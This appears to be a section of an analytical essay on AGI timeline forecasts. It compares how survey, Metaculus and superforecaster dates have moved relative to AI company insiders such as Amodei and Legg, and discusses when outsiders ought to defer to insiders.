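Amodei's even-odds date for his "country of geniuses" is early 2029 at the latest. If the real wait for AGI is three times as long as he forecast in February 2026, that date becomes early 2035. LEAP's experts imply about 2057, 31 years after their survey, so 2035 would mean they had overestimated the wait by a factor of about 3.4. Their error was larger than that on LiveCodeBench Pro, where five years of expected progress came almost at once, but much smaller on how widely people would use AI at work. If AGI forecasts turn out like the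 benchmark forecasts, the true date will be nearer to Amodei's than to LEAP's, but if they turn out like the forecasts about jobs and GDP, LEAP's later date could easily be right.

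## Whether outside forecasts have moved toward insiders' estimates

If insiders expect AGI early because they have better evidence, outside forecasts should move toward theirs as that evidence becomes public. Measuring this takes a little care. For any two groups,

gap = outside median date − insider median date

change in gap = change in outside date − change in insider date

It matters which group moved as well as whether the gap between them shrank. Suppose insiders start at 2030 and outsiders at 2050. The gap would fall from 20 years to 10 if only the outsiders moved to 2040. It would shrink by the same amount if only the insiders moved to 2040, but that would suggest that the outsiders had been right.

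The cleanest test puts the same question to the same people twice. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with LEAP's panelists in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. It asked how likely AI was to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. Nate Silver devised this scale to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. These are the average levels each group expected:

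| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Over the nine months, the gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. Both groups' estimates rose, but the superforecasters' rose about twice as much. The public fell further behind the experts, with the gap between them growing from 0.68 to 0.81.

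About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point. A small imbalance between those who raised their answers and those who lowered them can therefore account for much of the change in the averages.

The Richter result also shows two mostly outside groups converging with each other, so it doesn't test insiders against outsiders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that only 57 of the 277 experts in LEAP's second survey worked in industry. LEAP's AGI date comes from a single survey, so any trend in AGI dates has to come from older forecasts.

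### How the outside dates have moved

The table gives the year by which each forecaster or group saw a 50% chance, with the time of the forecast in brackets.

| Forecast | Dates |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2061 (2016), 2059 (2022), 2047 (2023), 2042 (December 2024) |
| AI Impacts, every occupation automatable | 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023), 2098 (December 2024) |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | About 2070 (2020), 2040 (October 2022), about 2031 (early 2025), 2033 (February 2026), 2032 (July 2026) |
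| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | 2028 (October 2022), 2028 (July 2026) |
| Superforecasters | 2060 (October 2022), about 2054 (spring 2026, with a different definition) |

#### Published researchers

The HLMI dates come from Portfolio. They barely changed for six years, then moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and another five years earlier by December 2024. (AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives 2060 for the 2022 survey, which differs too little from Portfolio's date to matter here.) ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and OpenAI's first reasoning model came out a few months before the December 2024 one. The timing suggests that these releases changed researchers' minds, though the surveys didn't ask why their estimates had changed.

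Some of the 2023 shift could have come from a change in who answered, because AI Impacts recruited from more venues that year. But researchers also gave earlier dates for most of the 32 specific tasks that the survey asked about in both years. 80,000 Hours gives the example of writing simple Python code. In 2022 researchers expected AI to be able to do this around 2027, and in 2023 they said 2025, although AI could arguably do it by then. Researchers were at least partly catching up with progress that was already visible.

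The two AI Impacts series look more alike if we convert the dates into waits. In 2022, researchers put HLMI 37 years away and the automation of every occupation 142 years away. By December 2024, the waits were 18 and 74 years. Both had roughly halved, so respondents seem to have concluded that milestones in general would arrive about twice as soon. The date for full automation moved by 66 years and the date for HLMI by 17, mostly because full automation was further away to begin with.

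Choosing a different starting point can make the trend disappear. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of researchers in about 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Half of all respondents gave a date before 2040 for a 50% chance of this, and the medians of the four groups ran from 2040 to 2050. This milestone was easier than AI Impacts' HLMI, so the similar dates in the December 2024 survey don't necessarily mean that researchers' expectations stayed the same through a decade of enormous progress.

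The Cybernews survey that Playtech reported in October 2026 had a median answer of three to five years. Adding that result to the end of the AI Impacts series would make researchers' estimates appear to move more than ten years earlier in less than two years, but much of the difference could come from a looser definition and a small sample of different people.

#### Metaculus and Samotsvety

Most of Metaculus's move toward earlier AGI dates came before ChatGPT, which people often credit with shortening everyone's timelines. According to 80,000 Hours, the site's users put AGI about 50 years away in 2020, or around 2070. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives their forecast on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, as 2040, about 30 years earlier. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for a report estimating AI timelines from computing power, also moved her median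 for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 between 2020 and 2022.

The published researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in mid-2022 still gave almost the same date as in 2016. People who followed AI forecasting as a hobby or a job apparently reacted to GPT-3 and later models, while most researchers reacted only after a chatbot became famous. This is a little surprising, since the researchers presumably had better access to the technical work. They may have had no reason to think about dates until somebody sent them a survey.

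Metaculus forecasts then moved away from insiders' estimates. Over the year to February 2026, the 25% and 50% dates each moved two years later, even though reasoning models kept improving. By July the forecast had moved slightly earlier, to October 2032. That forecast predates METR's November report on Anthropic, so it doesn't show how Metaculus users reacted to the report.

The forecast date for "weakly general" AI was 2028 in both October 2022 and July 2026, so the expected wait fell from about six years to two only because time passed.

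Between 2022 and 2023, Samotsvety, the group of forecasters with an unusual interest in AI, also moved its forecast to earlier dates. It was forecasting an AI that could pass an adversarial Turing test, in which a judge tries hard to expose the machine, against a top-5% human with access to experts. Hadshar gives the group's January 2023 probabilities as 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, although 80,000 Hours puts the first at about 28%. A straight line between 31% and 63% reaches 50% in about 2042. AI Impacts' respondents gave the same 50% date almost two years later, for a milestone defined differently.

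#### Superforecasters

The superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a median date of 2060 for "advanced AI", and the specialists gave 2046. To count as advanced AI, according to Hadshar, one system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, do well on interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play.

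LEAP's spring 2026 survey implies AGI dates of about 2054 for superforecasters and 2057 for experts. The superforecasters' date was 14 years later than the specialists' in 2022 and is now about three years earlier. However, the two surveys had different participants, and LEAP's definition of AGI looks much harder to meet than the 2022 list. If the definition had stayed the same, the superforecasters' date would probably have moved earlier by more than six years.

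Another tournament question is closer to LEAP's because it also depended on someone agreeing that AGI exists. It asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would do so by a given year. The median superforecaster gave 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. LEAP's superforecasters give 80% by 2100, and their forecasts imply 40% by 2047. The probability by mid-century has therefore roughly doubled, with little change in the probability by 2100.

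That comparison may still be too simple. Between November 2022 and February 2023, after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. This time, AGI meant cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or something comparably transformative. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least even odds, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. Hadshar concludes that their views appear inconsistent. Superforecasters have since moved by several years or by several decades, depending on which answer we start from.

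Growth in training compute has given superforecasters one clear reason to revise their timelines. Their forecasts of the cost and supply of computing power, when used in Cotra's model, implied a 20% chance that companies could afford enough of it for transformative AI by 2050, compared with 46% using Cotra's own inputs. 80,000 Hours notes that some of the superforecasters' predictions about growth in training compute have already proved false. Forecasters whose late dates depended on slow growth should have revised them, regardless of what they thought of the insiders.

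### A fixed insider estimate

Shane Legg is the clearest case of outsiders approaching an insider who stayed where he was. By 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, he was publicly giving AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and he gave the same figure in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in 2023. Comparing him with AI Impacts' respondents gives:

| Survey | HLMI date | Years later than Legg's 2028 | Researchers' wait ÷ Legg's wait |
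|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 33 | 45 ÷ 12 ≈ 3.8 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 31 | 37 ÷ 6 ≈ 6.2 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 19 | 24 ÷ 5 = 4.8 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 14 | 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 |

The gap in years between Legg's estimate and the researchers' more than halved. Legg's estimate didn't change, so all 19 years of the change came from the researchers. This is a strong result on the convergence test defined above.

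The last column shows that researchers' estimates moved further from Legg's in relative terms. In 2016 researchers expected to wait 3.8 times as long as he did, and by the end of 2024 they expected to wait 4.5 times as long. The gap in years can shrink even when neither group has adopted the other's view. Suppose one group expects to wait 40 years and another expects to wait 6, and then a new model persuades everybody that progress will be twice as fast. The waits become 20 and 3 years, and the gap shrinks from 34 years to 17, but the first group still expects to wait nearly seven times as long. Good news about AI will usually shrink the gap in years in this way, because people who already expect AGI soon have little room to move their estimates earlier.

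Metaculus forecasts converged with Legg's by both measures, at least for a while. In 2020, Metaculus users expected to wait about six times as long as he did. That ratio fell to about three in October 2022 and two in early 2025, but was back up to about 3.5 by February 2026.

Keeping the same date for over a decade can also reflect a real update, because a forecaster who learns only that AGI hasn't arrived yet should move their date later. Suppose that in 2011 Legg gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2018 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Once 2018 passed without AGI, the same beliefs would imply only a (0.5 − 0.1) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 44% chance by 2028. He could go back to 50% only if progress had been somewhat better than he expected.

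Legg is a selected example, since he is famous for this forecast partly because outside forecasts later moved toward it. Someone looking for an insider to trust in 2011 couldn't have known to pick him. His forecast is also still unverified, because 2028 is more than a year away. Late this year he raised his probability of AGI by 2028 to 65%, so outsiders who were approaching his old estimate now have further to go to match him.

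### Insiders who moved

The gap between Dario Amodei's estimates and the Metaculus forecast has stayed at roughly four or five years because both moved later. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. In February 2026, he gave even odds to his "country of geniuses" arriving within one to three years (early 2027 to early 2029). The two descriptions aren't identical, but his estimate seems to have moved one or two years later in 13 months. The Metaculus forecast moved about two years later over nearly the same period.

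Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have moved their forecasts in both directions. Their 2025 scenario was set in 2027. According to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), the project's new model in December 2025 forecast an Automated Coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, about four years later than its previous model had. 一色 attributes the change to physical limits such as power shortages, slow data-centre construction and chip supply, but the project attributes most of it to modelling automated AI research differently.

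Those dates were outputs of a model, and Kokotajlo's own dates were earlier. By April 2026 his median for an Automated Coder was mid-2028. In August, Lifland and colleagues said their timelines had become slightly shorter. In November, METR's estimates implied that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by an amount that *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. Lifland and colleagues then moved their forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027.

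A comparison made in December 2025 would have been quite misleading. The project's model forecast an Automated Coder in 2031 and Metaculus forecast AGI around 2033, so the two seemed to be converging on the early 2030s, largely because the specialists had lengthened their timelines. Eleven months later, the specialists' forecast had returned to 2027. An outsider who copied each change would have moved their own forecast several years later and then several years earlier.

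### What changes forecasters' minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that four months of debate in the 2022 tournament changed few minds, even among the most active participants, although participants were offered money for persuading others. That finding is mainly about the risk of catastrophe, but the results on the AGI questions were similar.

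Debate made the superforecasters agree more with each other. The standard deviation of their dates for advanced AI fell by 38% during the tournament, while the AI specialists' rose by 35%. On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters' standard deviation fell by 42% and the specialists' tripled. Only nine AI specialists answered the first question and five the second, so one or two people changing their minds could have produced the specialists' results. Still, the debate did not bring everyone to a common date.

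Participants who commented on the institute's announcement mostly blamed the format. One said that a comment thread had never changed his mind and that he kept wanting to set up calls. Another said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning, and that most people's notes seemed rushed. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. The dropout rate was 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so many of the people who were supposed to do the persuading had left by the end, and a better format might have changed more minds.

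The two sides also had few short-term disagreements to test. One commenter quotes the institute's finding that the forecasters most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both sides expect the same things over the next few years, they can't settle their disagreement by waiting to see what happens in that time. They could only argue about what happens later, and four months of argument apparently did little to persuade either side.

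Public results seem to have moved forecasts more than debate has. The HLMI date in AI Impacts' surveys moved by 12 years between mid-2022 and October 2023, compared with two years over the previous six years. Comparing the surveys with the tournament overstates the effect of events relative to debate, because the tournament followed the same people for a few months, while the surveys sampled different people more than a year apart. But the biology forecasts described earlier also converged after the forecasters saw the results of a trial.

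Strong benchmark results don't always raise forecasts by much. The Forecasting Research Institute found at the end of 2025 that benchmark scores had exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations, but LEAP's experts raised their average on the Richter scale by only 0.20. They may have thought, reasonably, that benchmark scores are weak evidence of how much AI will change society by 2040. Or they may have already put so much probability on the upper levels that their average had little room to rise.

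Some outside forecasters may have moved their dates earlier just because others did. Hadshar collected the arguments that tournament teams gave for early dates, including that other forecasts had recently moved earlier and that people who spend a lot of time thinking about timelines tend to have shorter ones. Learning from other forecasters can be sensible, but if superforecasters are watching Metaculus while Metaculus users are watching the AI Futures Project, a shift by all three is much weaker evidence than if each had reached the same conclusion independently.

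### Whether outsiders should adopt insiders' dates now

Outside forecasts keep moving closer to insiders' estimates, which could seem like a reason for outsiders to adopt the insiders' dates now.

The argument starts from a real principle. A rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way she will revise her probability. If she were sure that next year's evidence would take her from 20% to 80%, she already has whatever reason she needs to say 80% now. More generally,

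probability now = average of her possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is

Take an outsider who gives AGI by 2032 a 20% chance, while insiders give it 80%. She thinks that in two years she will either agree with the insiders or, if progress disappoints, fall to 10%. Let q be the chance that she ends up agreeing with them:

| Chance of ending up at 80% (q) | Probability she should give now |
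|---|---|
| 14% | 0.14 × 80% + 0.86 × 10% ≈ 20% |
| 25% | 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10% ≈ 28% |
| 60% | 0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 10% = 52% |
| 100% | 80% |

Her 20% forecast is consistent only if she thinks there is about a 14% chance she will be persuaded. If she privately expects to be persuaded, her forecast is too low and she should raise it, but she should raise it to 80% only if she is certain. People who argue for adopting insiders' dates usually don't estimate the chance of being persuaded.

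The history of outside forecasts doesn't imply that q is close to 100%. Extending past revisions in a straight line gives implausible results. The forecast wait on Metaculus fell from 50 years to five in about four years, and at that rate it would have reached zero five months later. Instead, the forecast date moved later. All three revisions in the AI Impacts series were toward earlier dates, but if each had been equally likely to go either way, there would still have been a one-in-four chance of all three going the same way. The series also mostly reflects one large surprise, how good language models turned out to be.

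Slow updating is a better reason to expect forecasts to move further. In 2023, researchers predicted that AI would be able to write simple Python code in 2025, though it arguably already could. People who haven't fully accounted for old evidence will predictably change their forecasts when they do. An outsider who suspects she is behind in this way should update now on the public evidence, which may or may not bring her as far as the insiders' estimates.

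The principle applies to probabilities but not to median dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same small chance of arriving every year, so her median is always 20 years away. Each year without AGI predictably moves her date one year later, and this isn't an error. Until AGI arrives, dates should on average drift later, because the earliest possibilities keep getting ruled out. Outside dates moved earlier despite this drift, which means the news between 2020 and 2024 pointed to considerably faster progress than outsiders had expected. The same drift makes Amodei's slip of a year or two unremarkable.

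Sceptics attribute the recent dates to habit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a "moving horizon" pattern, in which forecasters put AGI roughly 15 to 25 years away whenever someone asks them, though the evidence for it comes from a limited dataset. AI Impacts' last two surveys, at 24 and 18 years, fall within that range, so researchers' estimates may reflect the same habit. If so, a new survey this year would still give about 18 years, which would move the date to 2044. A date in the 2030s would be hard to explain this way. Metaculus' forecast of about six years is already well below the range.

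### Insider predictions that failed

Convergence looks more impressive than it should because people forget the cases where outsiders would have been wrong to follow insiders. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. There were no frontier AI companies then, but he was as close to an insider as anyone, and an outsider who adopted his date would have been wrong by decades. Geoffrey Hinton was working part-time at Google when he made his 2016 forecast about radiologists, and hospitals that took his advice to stop training them would have regretted it.

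Self-driving cars are probably the closest parallel to AGI, because several well-funded companies were racing to build something that already partly worked. In 2012 Google's Sergey Brin said that you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could experience self-driving cars. In 2019 Elon Musk promised over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Both predictions were years too early. But the insiders were right that the technology was possible. Companies now run driverless taxis in a number of cities, so the people who said it would never work were also wrong.

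These cases matter for estimating q. Suppose insiders in various fields made 20 bold predictions and five came true roughly on time. Someone who looks only at those five will set q at 100%, because outsiders ended up agreeing with insiders every time. Counting all 20 gives a q of 25%, and the outsider in the earlier example should then say 28% instead of 80%.

The failures are also a selected sample. People still quote Simon because he was so wrong, but they rarely repeat predictions from 1965 that turned out to be right. Estimating q fairly would require a list of insiders' predictions compiled before anyone knew the results, and no such list seems to exist for AI.

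Recent evidence should probably count for more than Simon's case. He had a few programs that proved theorems and played games, while today's insiders have years of measured improvement. Todd's finding that company leaders have recently been less wrong than outsiders is a good reason for outsiders with very late dates to move part of the way toward insiders' estimates, especially on what AI will be able to do in the next year or two. It is a weaker reason to adopt insiders' dates for AGI, since nobody has scored their forecasts that far ahead.

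An outside forecaster who wanted to follow insiders would have to choose which one. Shane Legg thinks AGI by 2028 is more likely than not, while Andrej Karpathy expects AI agents alone to take about a decade. If she followed whichever insider had the earliest date, outside forecasts would always seem to be behind.

Outside forecasters can defer too much to insiders, even when deferring makes an individual forecast more accurate. LEAP's forecast of 2050 is useful because several hundred people reached it by their own reasoning, however flawed. If they all adopted Amodei's date, the gap would disappear, but their forecast would no longer be an independent check on his.
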